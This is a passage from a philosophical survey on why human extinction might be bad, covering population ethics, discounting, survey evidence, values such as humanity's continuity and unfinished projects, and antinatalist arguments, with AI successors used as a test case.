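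The total view also implies that the childlessness case is almost as bad as the asteroid case. Nobody dies early in the childlessness case, so D is close to zero, but F is as large as in the asteroid case. The deaths of 8.2 billion people make the asteroid case worse by less than two thousandths of one per cent. Anyone who finds this incredible has a reason to doubt the total view. Its supporters can reply that an outcome can be worse without anyone having done wrong.

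### Happy children and miserable children

Most people think a couple have no duty to have a child just because it would be happy, but do have a duty not to have a child who would suffer all its life. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. Narveson's argument accounts for both judgments. On the total view, it is puzzling that there is no duty to have a happy child, since a happy life adds to the total just as a miserable one subtracts from it.

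Supporters of the total view can explain the difference by how much each duty would demand of the parents. Pregnancy and parenthood are very demanding, and people are seldom morally required to give up so much for someone else's benefit. Not having a child who would suffer is usually less of a sacrifice. A happy life could therefore make the world better without anyone having a duty to create it.

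That explanation does not help when creating people requires no sacrifice. Imagine a button that would create a distant planet with a billion happy people on it, without burdening anyone. Someone who saw no reason to press it would be applying the asymmetry to outcomes as well as to duties. People seem divided about this. In their first experiment, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely).

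But applying the asymmetry to outcomes can make extinction look desirable. If happy lives add nothing and miserable lives count against the future, F can never be above zero. Suppose one person in a hundred in Sagan's future had a life worse than nothing. That would be 5 trillion bad lives, the 495 trillion good ones would do nothing to make up for them, and it would be better if humanity had no future at all. Most people who find the asymmetry attractive would not want to go that far. Mogensen has written a paper against the inference, with the title "Do not go gentle", in which he denies that the asymmetry supports antinatalism, the view that people should not have children. (David Benatar's case for antinatalism rests on a different asymmetry, between absent pleasures and absent pains.)

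One way to resist the conclusion is to hold that good lives can cancel out bad ones but add no value beyond that. A mostly happy future would then be neutral, and F would be zero. This preserves the equivalence view, but it is odd that happiness can compensate for misery while any further happiness has no value.

### People who owe their existence to a policy

Equivalence theorists can answer Parfit with the person-affecting view. If humanity dies out, there is nobody for whom the missing future is worse, so F is zero however many people would have lived. The main difficulty for this answer is that our choices affect who will exist as well as how well off they will be.

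In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Parfit describes a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later, radiation leaks out and kills and injures thousands of people. We can assume that the same people would have been born whether or not he checked the tank. The leak is therefore worse for them, so the person-affecting view can condemn his laziness even though none of them was alive when he neglected the tank.

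Now suppose that a government adopts a policy of cheap nuclear power and careless burial that leads to the same leak. A policy on that scale changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive. After two centuries, there may be nobody alive who would have existed under the safer policy. The leak is bad for its victims, but they would never have lived if the government had chosen differently. If their lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them.

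Hardly anyone concludes that the policy was acceptable. Parfit called this the non-identity problem and thought no ordinary principle about harming people could explain what was wrong with such a policy. He even suggested keeping the point from the people who decide on nuclear energy, because they would be more likely to choose well if they still held the false belief that the risky policy would be worse for those it killed.

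The non-identity problem is a serious objection to a strict person-affecting view, but it does not establish the total view. To condemn the policy, we need only say that, if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who could have lived instead. This principle does not imply that a larger population is better than a smaller one, or that any population is better than none. Parfit used the name "Theory X" for a theory that would solve the problem without other unacceptable results, and he admitted that he had not found one.

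Some positions fall between the total view and the person-affecting view. Chappell (2024), in *QB*, distinguishes reasons to care about particular people from impersonal reasons to make the world better, and thinks the most plausible weight for future people is between equal concern and none. Beard and Kaczmarek (2024), in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, describe a case by the economist Partha Dasgupta that supports this. We can either save someone who would live another 50 happy years, or let that person die and create someone else who would live for 50 equally happy years. The amount of well-being is the same, yet many people think we have more reason to save the existing person.

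Under a compromise of this sort, F can still be much larger than D. If a possible life counted for a thousandth as much as an existing one, F would be about 61 times D. To avoid Parfit's conclusion, one has to give possible lives almost no weight, or deny that small claims add up across people, as contractualists do.

### Whether more lives are always better

Critics of the total view also object to adding up lives at all. Parfit considered a population of ten billion people whose lives are as good as those of the luckiest people today. On the total view, some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better, because enough small amounts of well-being add up to more than any large one. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view therefore implies that extinction could be an immense loss even if all future lives were barely worth living.

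Averaging instead of adding avoids this, but has other strange results. If the best history is the one with the highest average quality of life, it might be better for only Adam and Eve ever to have lived than for a billion billion people to follow them with lives almost as good. Whether it is good to have a child, or for humanity to go extinct, would also depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since their lives are part of the average. Parfit thought it absurd that research in Egyptology could bear on whether to have children, and it seems no more relevant to whether humanity should end.

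Another suggestion is that extra happy lives have value, but only up to a limit in any one period. If the badness of suffering has no such limit, the suffering of a tiny minority in a large enough population would outweigh the happiness of everyone else. Parfit believed that the badness of suffering could not have a limit, and concluded that the value of happy lives should not have one either.

Even people who accept a limit of this kind have some reason to think F is large. Sagan's 500 trillion people would live about 5 billion at a time over 100,000 lifetimes, and each new period would add more value. A limit on how much value a single period can contain does little to reduce the total, which is large mainly because the future is long.

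### Giving less weight to later lives

Economists routinely count distant benefits for less than immediate ones. The usual formula derives from the work of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the rate at which a society should discount future consumption, g is the rate of economic growth, and η measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people become richer. If our descendants will be richer than we are, an extra pound will matter less to them, which is a reason to discount their consumption but not their lives. F depends on δ, the pure time preference, which is the rate at which well-being itself counts for less because it comes later.

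Even a small δ greatly reduces F. With a stable population of 8.2 billion and lives of 100 years, 82 million people are born each year. If δ is 1 per cent, all the births from now on, however long humanity lasts, count for about 8.2 billion lives at most. F then equals D, instead of being 100,000 times as large. If δ is 0.1 per cent, F is ten times D, and if δ is 2 per cent, F is half of D. Parfit's ranking would only just hold at a rate of 1 per cent, and would not hold at 2 per cent.

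Ramsey wrote in his 1928 paper that a pure time preference, which gives well-being less weight merely because it comes later, was "ethically indefensible", and most moral philosophers agree with him. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the well-being of someone born in a thousand years would matter less than a twenty-thousandth as much as that of someone born today. It is hard to see why a person's date of birth would justify such a difference.

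Beard and Kaczmarek agree that it would be absurd to think present well-being is better in itself than future well-being, but they argue that we may still have reasons to be less concerned about later people. Later people will probably be better off, and we have closer ties to the next few generations than to remote ones. Some of the people we might provide for will never exist, and we can affect people in the future but they cannot affect us.

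Beard and Kaczmarek base their main argument on this last fact and illustrate it with two collapsed mineshafts. The only tunnel between them is so steep that rescuers can get from shaft A to shaft B but not back. You are in shaft A and can save one trapped miner, in either A or B. They think you should give priority to the miners in A, because nobody in B can reach them, whereas the miners in B can get help from both sides. In the same way, only people alive today can help people alive today, while future people can get help from us and from one another.

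They also worry about how much the present generation would otherwise have to give up. The economist Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment that would give every later generation a small benefit for ever. If these benefits count in full, almost any sacrifice by the first generation is worth making, which Arrow found unacceptable. Similarly, if F is 61,000 times D, people today might have to make enormous sacrifices for a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

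Beard and Kaczmarek think that discounting weakens the case for preventing extinction only slightly, and that it matters mostly for small improvements to an already good future. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic if δ is constant, since a rate of 1 per cent removes almost all of F.

Their mineshaft argument supports their conclusion better. The miners in shaft B have a weaker claim on us because somebody else can save them. Nobody in the future will be able to undo human extinction, so that reason for discounting doesn't apply to it. Future people will probably be wealthy, but that is a reason to give them less, not a reason to let there be none of them. Closer ties could still justify discounting, because we might reasonably care less about our most remote descendants even if they depend on us entirely.

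The future may be cut short anyway. The British economist Nicholas Stern allowed for this in his 2006 review of climate change by assuming a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. If that risk never changed, humanity could expect to last about another thousand years, or ten lifetimes, and F would be only about ten times D.

But the risk may not stay constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay replying to calculations of this kind, suggests that we could reasonably put a 5 or 10 per cent chance on some development, such as space settlement, making humanity's long-term survival secure. A 5 per cent chance of Sagan's future amounts to an expected 25 trillion lives, about 3,000 times D. The size of F therefore depends heavily on whether humanity can ever become safe, which is not an ethical question. Wilkinson thinks that anyone who wants to reject longtermism, the view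 that our effects on the far future matter most, would do better to dispute facts of this sort than to change their moral theory.

### Whether the future would be good

All these figures assume that future lives would be good on balance. Suppose that 90 per cent of the people in Sagan's future had lives worth 50 units of well-being, but the other 10 per cent had dreadful lives worth minus 500. The average would be minus 5 units, and F would be negative. Multiplying by 500 trillion would then make extinction an enormous gain.

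Even philosophers who hope for a splendid future are careful about predicting one. Parfit wrote in his last book that our descendants might make the future very good, and Mogensen comments that "might" is much weaker than "will". Ord says he is describing humanity's potential, not making a prophecy.

Uncertainty about whether future lives will be good does not by itself defeat the argument. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that future lives will be worth 50 units on average and a 40 per cent chance that they will be worth minus 50. The expected value is 10 units a life, so F is a fifth of what it would be if we were sure of the good future. That is still about 12,000 times D, unless one gives extra weight to avoiding the worse result. But if the probabilities were reversed, F would be negative by the same amount. Nobody can reliably estimate these probabilities, so the sign of F is a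 much more serious problem for the argument than its size.

### What people say about Parfit's comparison

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction that most people would disagree with him. They report results from samples of the British public, the US public and students at the University of Oxford. Their abstract gives a total of 2,507 participants, but the groups described in the paper add up to 2,485.

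Of the 183 Americans surveyed first, 78 per cent said human extinction would be bad. Asked how strongly they felt it needed to be prevented, they gave an average answer of 6.01 on a seven-point scale. They expected the future to be roughly as good as the present, and those with higher expectations thought extinction would be worse.

The researchers then gave other participants a version of Parfit's comparison in which there is no catastrophe, or a catastrophe immediately kills either 80 or 100 per cent of the world's population. They avoided the word "peace" because of its positive associations, and did not mention nuclear war because they saw no reason to specify the kind of catastrophe. They lowered Parfit's 99 per cent to 80 to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference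 in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dying. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants, assigned at random, saw one of four variations. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. The third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe but not from extinction. In the last, humanity would enjoy a utopian future without war, crime or depression if it survived, even if it first needed time to recover. The Oxford students saw only the original and utopian versions.

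The researchers also gave those two versions to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the percentage of each group who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only people who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People killed, no prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
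| Zebras killed | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| People made sterile | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Long-term prompt | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when nobody prompted them. Schubert and colleagues think participants concentrated on the victims and neglected the future. The zebra version supports the claim about victims, since people presumably feel less for individual zebras and so find it easier to think about the species. The sterility version also supports it in the British sample, but in the US sample the difference from the original version was not statistically significant.

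Some participants may have had another reason for their answer, because the original version did not say whether the survivors would recover. Someone who accepted the total view but thought civilisation would probably never recover from losing 80 per cent of its people should have said that the first difference was greater. The long-term prompt both addressed the doubt about recovery and drew attention to the future, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

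The results for the US public and the students largely repeated those for the British public. The 2019 study recruited its British participants online, and only 35 per cent of them were women. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,147 people in the United States and China, who considered preventing extinction a priority but only one among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, while participants thought it would have to be around 30 per cent before prevention became the highest priority. Hearing arguments did little to change how important participants thought prevention was. ORI's *The End of the World*, a project that began in May 2025, is to include nationally representative surveys.

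Surveys cannot settle whether extinction is uniquely bad. Large majorities have been wrong about moral questions before, including slavery, and the participants devoted to reducing existential risk are no more authoritative, since the researchers chose them for that commitment. The findings are still relevant because philosophers on both sides often appeal to what seems obvious. Further-loss theorists cannot claim that everyone already agrees with Parfit. But the 23 per cent figure gives little support to equivalence theorists, because most participants judged extinction uniquely bad once they imagined a wonderful future.

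Participants who scored higher on a test of whether people check their first, intuitive answer were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought carefully about the question. That is possible, but doing well on trick questions doesn't show that someone is good at ethics, and a prompt to think about the future may push people towards one answer rather than just help them reflect.

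It is also unclear what the participants who agreed with Parfit thought would be lost. In the utopian version, participants read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever, which no other version mentioned. Some may have been thinking about the happy people who would never live, and others about the lost knowledge and culture.

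## Assessing losses other than well-being

People who would mourn the lost knowledge and culture more than the happy people who never lived belong to Parfit's second group, for whom science, art and moral progress matter most. They can think extinction dreadful without believing that extra happy people make the world better. But they have to say what the world would lose, and whether anyone other than humans could keep it going. The case in which AIs succeed humanity is a good test, provided that the humans dwindle peacefully. If the AIs have at least as much total well-being as humans would have had, the total view gives no reason to regret the change, but people who value something else may well regret it.

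### Cherishing humanity for its own sake

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, rejects the argument that we should keep humanity going in order to add happy lives. He thinks adding people whose lives are worth living often makes the world neither better nor worse. He also points out an odd consequence of the argument, which Finneron-Burns describes. If happy lives were all that mattered, it would be just as good for many trillions of people to live at once and then go extinct as for the same number to live over a much longer period. The first outcome is hardly what people mean when they hope humanity will survive.

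Frick argues instead from humanity's final value, meaning its value for its own sake. He compares humanity to wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures, and lists complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons and a sense of history among the things that make it special. He argues that appreciating something with this kind of value involves caring whether it survives. For example, a person who claims to see the value of an ancient language but does not care whether it dies out has failed to appreciate it. But appreciating the language does not require wanting as many languages as possible. In the same way, people can want humanity to last without wanting it to be more numerous. Frick leaves open how strong the reasons arising from humanity's final value are and exactly what they are reasons to do.

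Finneron-Burns objects that because humans die, preserving humanity requires creating new people. We can protect the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting more sphinxes, but humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones. If humanity is simply all the humans there are, Frick has to want more humans after all. If it is something more than that, he has to explain how it could continue without new people.

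Frick can accept the comparison with a forest. A forester plants saplings for the sake of the forest, and this gives her no reason to make the forest bigger. The comparison is less comfortable in two other ways: people would be creating children partly for the sake of something other than the children, and parents, unlike trees, can choose whether to reproduce. In the childlessness case, Frick's view gives us a reason to regret the end of humanity even though everyone chose it freely, but it does not show that anyone had to have a child to prevent it.

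The happy AIs could have every capacity on Frick's list. But we cherish particular things. Someone who loved the Sphinx, for example, would not feel that a finer statue in the same place made up for its destruction. On this view, replacing us would be a real loss even if our successors were just as valuable. Mogensen groups Frick with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended the conservation of existing valuable things. On that outlook, radically alien descendants would not count as part of humanity.

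The loss might be smaller if the successors grew up within human culture. Frick imagines that each generation of humans starts from scratch, without knowing that the previous one existed. He thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would then be gone, even though the species survived. So he wants to protect, among other things, a continuous history, which successors could partly carry on.

### Wanting what we value to last

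Besides his doomsday and infertility scenarios, Samuel Scheffler makes the more general claim that to value something is, in part, to want it to last. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen, 2023) describes this as a conservative impulse inherent in valuing. If a woman says she values choral singing but doesn't care that it is about to disappear forever, we doubt that she values it much. Most of the practices and institutions that people value need people to maintain them, so anyone who values them already has a reason to want humanity to continue.

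This reason depends on what people happen to be attached to. Fanciullo notes that Scheffler also believes in reasons that do not depend on attachment. These reasons come from the value of humanity itself and favour extending the chain of generations under conditions in which people can flourish.

Valuing something does not always involve wanting it to last. Frick credits the philosopher Christine Korsgaard with the point that some valuable things are fleeting by nature. Someone can love a concert without wanting it to go on for ever, and Frick suggests that the right attitude to such things is to savour them rather than cherish them. Scheffler therefore needs a reason to think that human history is more like a language than a concert. People's desire for it to last is some evidence of this, but they could be wrong to want it to last, as they could be about an unjust institution.

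How much a happy successor would preserve depends on what people value. According to Knutzen, Scheffler thinks we are attached to a form of life with a particular culture and history, and not merely to a biological species. AIs that went on singing the same songs and arguing about the same books would continue some of that form of life, but they could not satisfy a person's wish for their own family to continue. If there were no successor, an archive might preserve the text of a play, but nobody would perform it.

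### Leaving the story unfinished

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett denied that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them. But in 1978 he wrote that it would be "a shame if the story stopped soon", because some of humanity's long-term endeavours were incomplete. He called this his "pro-humanity stand" and regarded it as a personal preference, so he did not claim that others had to share it.

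Knutzen tries to turn the preference into a reason that others could accept. He distinguishes perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going, from progress-value, the value of completing a worthwhile project or getting closer to completing it. He assumes that art has no overall goal, so people can keep making it but can't get closer to finishing it. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can get closer to it by building on the work of the last.

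Knutzen compares this to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. If the team wins, the early runners share in the victory even though they died long before the finish. But he does not want his argument to rest too much on personal credit, since it would be narcissistic to care about humanity's achievements only because one had contributed to them. He also does not think that finishing is good in itself, since there is no reason to complete a worthless project.

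Knutzen would find it meaningful for future people to discover a unified theory of all physical forces even if the discovery left everyone's well-being exactly as it was. The example sets aside the reason a supporter of the total view might give for valuing scientific progress, that it makes people better off. Knutzen also compares two futures with the same population and the same average well-being throughout. In the first, humanity stagnates for ten million years. In the second, it reaches its full cultural potential and dies out after one million. The first contains ten times as much well-being, but Knutzen considers the second more meaningful and thinks this gives us some reason to choose it, though he does not say how strong a reason.

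He raises a good objection to his own view, using an example in which people stand in a chain across the Earth and hold lights in a pattern that would look beautiful from space. The exercise is pointless because nobody is in space to see it and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it. The objection is that scientific progress would also be pointless if it made nobody better off.

Knutzen replies that the objection assumes that only well-being can give an activity a point, which he denies. He adds that science, unlike the lights, pursues something of value and gives meaning to the lives of those who take part. The point about meaning does not help him much, because a meaningful life is plausibly a better life, and a supporter of the total view can count that as well-being. The point about value is more persuasive, because somebody understands the theory, whereas nobody ever sees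 the pattern of lights.

This account explains why the deaths of the thousand people who were about to repopulate the Earth could seem worse than an earthquake that killed far more, because they were the last people who could continue humanity's projects. Unlike the total view, however, it doesn't explain why extinction would be bad if humanity had never taken on projects of this kind or had completed them all, since extinction would then leave nothing unfinished. Knutzen accepts this limit and offers his account as only part of the explanation of why extinction is bad.

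Happy AIs that continued our work in physics after we were gone could complete our unfinished business. Knutzen describes future humans as carrying the baton, but the value of understanding nature does not seem to depend on which species understands it. Finneron-Burns associates the idea of unfinished business with Bruce Tonn, who suggested that future generations of artificial life might deserve the same ethical consideration as future humans. However, successors that were happy but had no curiosity would leave science as incomplete as it would be if an asteroid had killed us.

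### Owing something to the dead

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020) that we would wrong many people who have already lived if we let humanity end, even if everyone alive agreed to it. These people made grave sacrifices for the benefit of later generations. According to the passage that Fanciullo quotes, those sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. This is a clever answer to contractualists, who want to know which individual could object to a peaceful and voluntary extinction. Even if the unborn have no complaint, the people who made these sacrifices could have one, because they did exist.

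In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2022), Finneron-Burns replies, first, that it is unclear what it takes to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. Suppose a woman died in 1944 to free her country from occupation, and three generations have since lived in freedom. If that is enough to make her sacrifice worthwhile, extinction now would not change that. If the benefits have to continue for ever, no sacrifice can be worthwhile, because humanity will end some day. Second, she argues that Kaczmarek and Beard assume without support that people benefit from being brought into existence. Someone who rejects that assumption will deny that people who never live miss out on a benefit that past sacrifices secured for them.

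Fanciullo calls this critique convincing, and it refutes the general claim that extinction would make past sacrifices worthless. The obligation is more plausible where people made sacrifices specifically so that humanity would survive, because extinction would then defeat their purpose. Even so, a gift doesn't usually oblige anyone to use it. A grandfather who saves all his life for his great-grandchildren's education doesn't oblige his grandchildren to have children.

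If it is enough that somebody benefits, then happy AIs that enjoyed the knowledge and freedom won by earlier people could make some of those people's sacrifices worthwhile. But those who made the sacrifices were presumably thinking of human descendants, and strangers spending the money would not make the grandfather's plan a success. A memorial could honour the dead after everyone had gone, but it would not satisfy Kaczmarek and Beard, who require that there be later people with good lives.

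### Keeping responsibility in the world

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that modern technology called for a new moral principle. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he told people to act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. His model of responsibility was a newborn baby, whose helplessness immediately obliges whoever is there to care for it. Such obligations can be met only if there are beings able to take responsibility, so Jonas considered it our first responsibility to make sure that these beings continue to exist. He did not base this on the rights of unborn individuals, since he thought they had none. He also thought that even if individuals may sometimes give up their own lives, humanity has no right to commit suicide.

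Toby Ord makes a similar claim on a larger scale. In the passage Finneron-Burns quotes, he writes that humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and can examine the world and decide to do what is best. He fears that if we fail, the push towards what is best or just will vanish from the world. If there are no moral agents elsewhere in the universe, human extinction would end all moral action.

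Narveson's point that nobody has a duty to create more duties applies here too, since if there were no responsible beings, no responsibility would go unmet. Knutzen argues similarly about justice. We ought to make sure that people do not go hungry if humanity continues, but he does not think this is a reason for it to continue, whereas finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be. *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a book review in The New Atlantis, quotes David Benatar's blunter question, "What is so special about a world that contains moral agents and rational deliberators?"

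Rarity alone would not make us valuable, even if we were the only moral agents in the universe. Moral agents are the only beings who can do wrong, so a universe without them would contain no injustice. Ord's claim is more convincing if he means that moral agents can make things better, for example by relieving the suffering of animals. But then their value depends on what they do and on whether anyone else could do it. The claim that the loss would be cosmic also depends on whether we are alone, which nobody knows.

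Ord would accept some successors to human beings, since he counts any new moral agents we create as part of humanity. Whether AIs preserved what he values would depend on whether they responded to moral reasons, not on whether they were happy. Jonas's argument seems to lead to the same conclusion, because it starts from the capacity for responsibility. Jonas himself would probably have resisted that conclusion, since he insisted on genuine human life and distrusted attempts to remake human beings by technology.

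### Whether rational activity explains the loss

In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* (*The Philosophical Quarterly*), Clifton examines the view that the real loss in extinction would be rational activity itself, which includes both science and moral choice. He treats this view as a promising rival to utilitarianism but concludes, with regret, that it explains the badness of extinction less well. On the rational activity view, postponing extinction matters if it ensures that rational activity continues, whereas on the utilitarian account it matters if it maximises the net sum of happiness.

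Clifton starts with two objections to the utilitarian account, which correspond to objections to the total view. The first is that we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create happy people. The second is that it would matter terribly if extinction prevented a utopia, but not if it prevented a dystopia. Clifton argues that utilitarians cannot explain this difference, because a dystopia may contain a greater net sum of happiness than a utopia.

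Suppose, for example, that the utopia has 5 billion people, each with a life worth 90 units of well-being, for a total of 450 billion. The dystopia has 9.5 billion masters, whose lives are worth 60 units each, and 500 million slaves, whose lives are worth minus 100 each. The masters' 570 billion units and the slaves' minus 50 billion add up to 520 billion. If well-being is all that matters, it would be worse for extinction to prevent the dystopia than to prevent the utopia.

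Utilitarians could answer that people imagine a dystopia as having more misery than happiness, in which case utilitarianism also implies that extinction would be no loss. This explains some of our reaction but probably not all of it. Many people who understood the figures would still see no urgent reason to keep humanity going for the sake of the slave-owners' comfort.

According to Clifton, the rational activity view faces analogous objections that are harder to answer. One is that we have reason to make existing people happy but not to create happy people, and the same is true of making people rational. A teacher who helps a child reason well has done something for the child, but if a couple have no child, nobody goes without an education. A utilitarian can at least reply that a happy life is good for the person who lives it. The ability to reason is not obviously good for someone whose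 life is wretched, since it may only help her understand how wretched it is.

The slave society is also a problem for the rational activity view. The masters keep accounts and the slaves plan their escape, so rational activity continues there as it does in the utopia. If its continuation is what matters, extinction would be an equally serious loss in both cases. It would be a loss even if the slaves greatly outnumbered the masters and total well-being were negative, when the utilitarian account would favour extinction. Jonas and Ord could try to avoid this by valuing responsible or moral action rather than reasoning as such, but they too would have to explain why we should create new people who act responsibly, and not only get existing people to do so.

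On the rational activity view, any successor that reasons is acceptable, whether or not it is happy. Even the empty-machine case might be acceptable, if rational activity requires no experience. Clifton concludes that critics of the utilitarian account should look for a different alternative.

### Weighing humanity against the lives in it

Most people who believe in these other values think the quality of people's lives matters too. Frick wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", Scheffler wants flourishing generations, and Kaczmarek and Beard want lives worth living. Fanciullo thinks they must include quality of life, since otherwise a future full of horrific lives could be good overall. But if both humanity's survival and the quality of people's lives matter, the two will conflict in some futures, and he argues that nobody can plausibly resolve these conflicts.

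Suppose that each of the 500 trillion people in Sagan's future will have a life that is either barely worth living, with a value of 1 unit, or barely not worth living, with a value of minus 1. The alternative is a gentle extinction in which nobody dies early, with a value of zero.

If all the future lives are barely good, their total value is 500 trillion units, and nearly everyone will prefer survival. If all are barely bad, the total is minus 500 trillion, and Fanciullo presumes that even people who place special value on humanity will prefer extinction. If half are good and half are bad, the total is zero, so any extra value in humanity's survival makes survival better. If just one of those good lives is bad instead, the total falls to minus 2. Is survival still better than extinction?

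If making one barely good life barely bad is enough to make extinction preferable, the extra value of humanity's survival appears to be no more than 2 units, the difference between those two lives. Frick and Scheffler surely meant that it is worth much more than that. If one change is not enough, we can go on making lives worse, one at a time, until extinction becomes preferable. That takes 50 trillion changes if humanity's survival is worth 100 trillion units, and 150 trillion if it is worth 300 trillion. Fanciullo sees no principled reason for choosing one figure over another. If only the well-being of future lives counts, extinction is better as soon as total well-being falls below zero.

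Defenders of the extra value could refuse to give a figure. Fanciullo considers Parfit's example of whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Perhaps neither was, but they were not exactly equal either, because one more good paper would not have made Einstein the greater. Survival with slightly negative total well-being might likewise be "imprecisely equal" to extinction, neither better nor worse. Fanciullo replies that survival must still become definitely worse than extinction at some point before all the lives are bad, and any choice of that point looks arbitrary.

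He admits that this does not prove the extra values unreal. There may be a fact about how much humanity's survival is worth even if we cannot discover it. The complaint about arbitrariness also applies beyond extinction. Nobody can say exactly how much public safety is worth a given loss of liberty, but few people conclude that either has no value. Even counting well-being alone gives precise answers only after someone decides how bad a life must be for its value to fall below zero.

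Fanciullo has since supplied part of a better reply himself. In *Human extinction and conditional value*, Fanciullo (2025) distinguishes "outright" value views from "conditional" ones, on which humanity's survival has extra value only if some further condition is met, for instance that future lives are good on balance. He argues that many conditional views avoid the recent objections entirely, although they face a challenge of their own.

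Suppose survival is worth an extra 100 trillion units when the total well-being of future lives is zero or more, and nothing extra when it is negative. Changing one life from barely good to barely bad can then make extinction the better outcome by 2 units. But the extra value can make a much larger difference than that. If everyone in the future had a barely good life, it would raise the loss from extinction from 500 trillion units to 600 trillion. The 2024 argument is mainly about whether extinction is better or worse than survival, and so leaves out how much worse it might be.

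This version is awkward because a tiny change to one person's life wipes out 100 trillion units of value. A defender can avoid the sudden drop by letting the extra value grow gradually as people's lives improve, starting from zero when lives are neutral on balance. That fits Frick's demand for flourishing, and it still differs from the total view if doubling the population would not double the extra value. However, it doesn't explain how large the extra value is. Someone who accepts it can say that the end of a flourishing humanity would be worse than the loss of well-being alone, but not whether it would be slightly worse or twice as bad.

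### What would have to survive

The table shows what would have to survive for each value to continue. "Another rational being" means a non-human successor that can reason, whether or not it is happy. A record of the past means archives, monuments and the like, with nobody left to use them.

| Value | Does it require *Homo sapiens*? | Would another rational being be enough? | Would a record of the past be enough? |
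|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's final value | Yes, or descendants much like us | Not if it is radically alien | No |
| The survival of what people value | Only where people are attached to humans as such | Yes, for practices that it continues | Only for objects such as texts and paintings |
| Unfinished business | No | Yes, if it takes up the work | No |
| Obligations to past generations | Only if the sacrifices were for human descendants alone | Yes, if it benefits from them and has a good life | Only if we owe the dead nothing but remembrance |
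| The capacity for responsibility | Yes, in Jonas's own wording | Yes, by the logic of his argument, if it can take responsibility | No |
| Moral agency in the universe | No | Yes, if it responds to moral reasons | No |
| Rational activity | No | Yes | No |

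## Testing the arguments that extinction would be better

Frick, Scheffler and Ord each describe something the world would lose if humanity died out. Pro-extinctionists can admit these losses and still think the world would gain more from an end to human suffering or to the harm humans do to other living things. A newer argument is that a terrible future is not worth risking, even if a wonderful one is more likely.

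Each of these arguments compares outcomes, but it can be wrong to bring about a better outcome. If a surgeon killed one patient and gave his organs to five others, more people would survive, but hardly anyone thinks the surgeon may do it. To show that extinction is permissible to bring about, the arguments need another premise, for example that people should always do whatever has the best results. Roberts states such a premise openly when she sets out the antinatalist's position, while other writers assume one without saying so. She provisionally accepts a close connection between how good outcomes are and which choices are right. On the antinatalist's position, it follows that choosing extinction is obligatory and choosing survival is wrong, even if all the additional people would have been happy and would have made nobody else worse off.

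### Lives not worth starting

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that a blind will drives everything people do, and that they suffer while they want something and soon get bored once they have it. Mogensen quotes his remark that it would have been much better if the Sun had produced as little life on the Earth as on the Moon. Schopenhauer's remedy was self-denial. In 1869, Eduard von Hartmann wrote that he expected people to realise that life contains more pain than pleasure as civilisation advanced. He hoped they would eventually join in willing the whole universe out of existence. Philipp Mainländer taught in 1876 that the world is what remains of a God who wanted to stop existing, and he recommended chastity so that humanity could stop existing too.

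Few people now accept the metaphysics behind these systems, but the claim that lives contain more bad than good does not depend on it. Most people would deny that this claim is true of their own lives. In an international survey that Mogensen cites, about 84 per cent of respondents said they were very happy or quite happy. The South African philosopher David Benatar replies that psychological biases make such reports unreliable, and that the quality of human life is "quite awful". Bias may well lead people to overrate their lives somewhat, but it is much harder to believe that most people have lives that are bad on balance without realising it. However, surveys also miss people who died young or are too ill to answer.

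Benatar has another argument that does not depend on how bad lives are. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he compares a person's existing with that person's never existing:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

In the first row, never existing has an advantage over existing. In the second row, Benatar thinks existing has no advantage, because the missing pleasure deprives nobody of anything. Never existing is therefore better in one row and worse in neither, so coming into existence is a net harm if the life contains any pain, even a single pinprick in a long and blissful life. Benatar concludes that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life.

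Benatar defends this lopsided table by saying it explains judgments most people already make, including the procreation asymmetry. For example, we also feel sorry for people who suffer in a distant country, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

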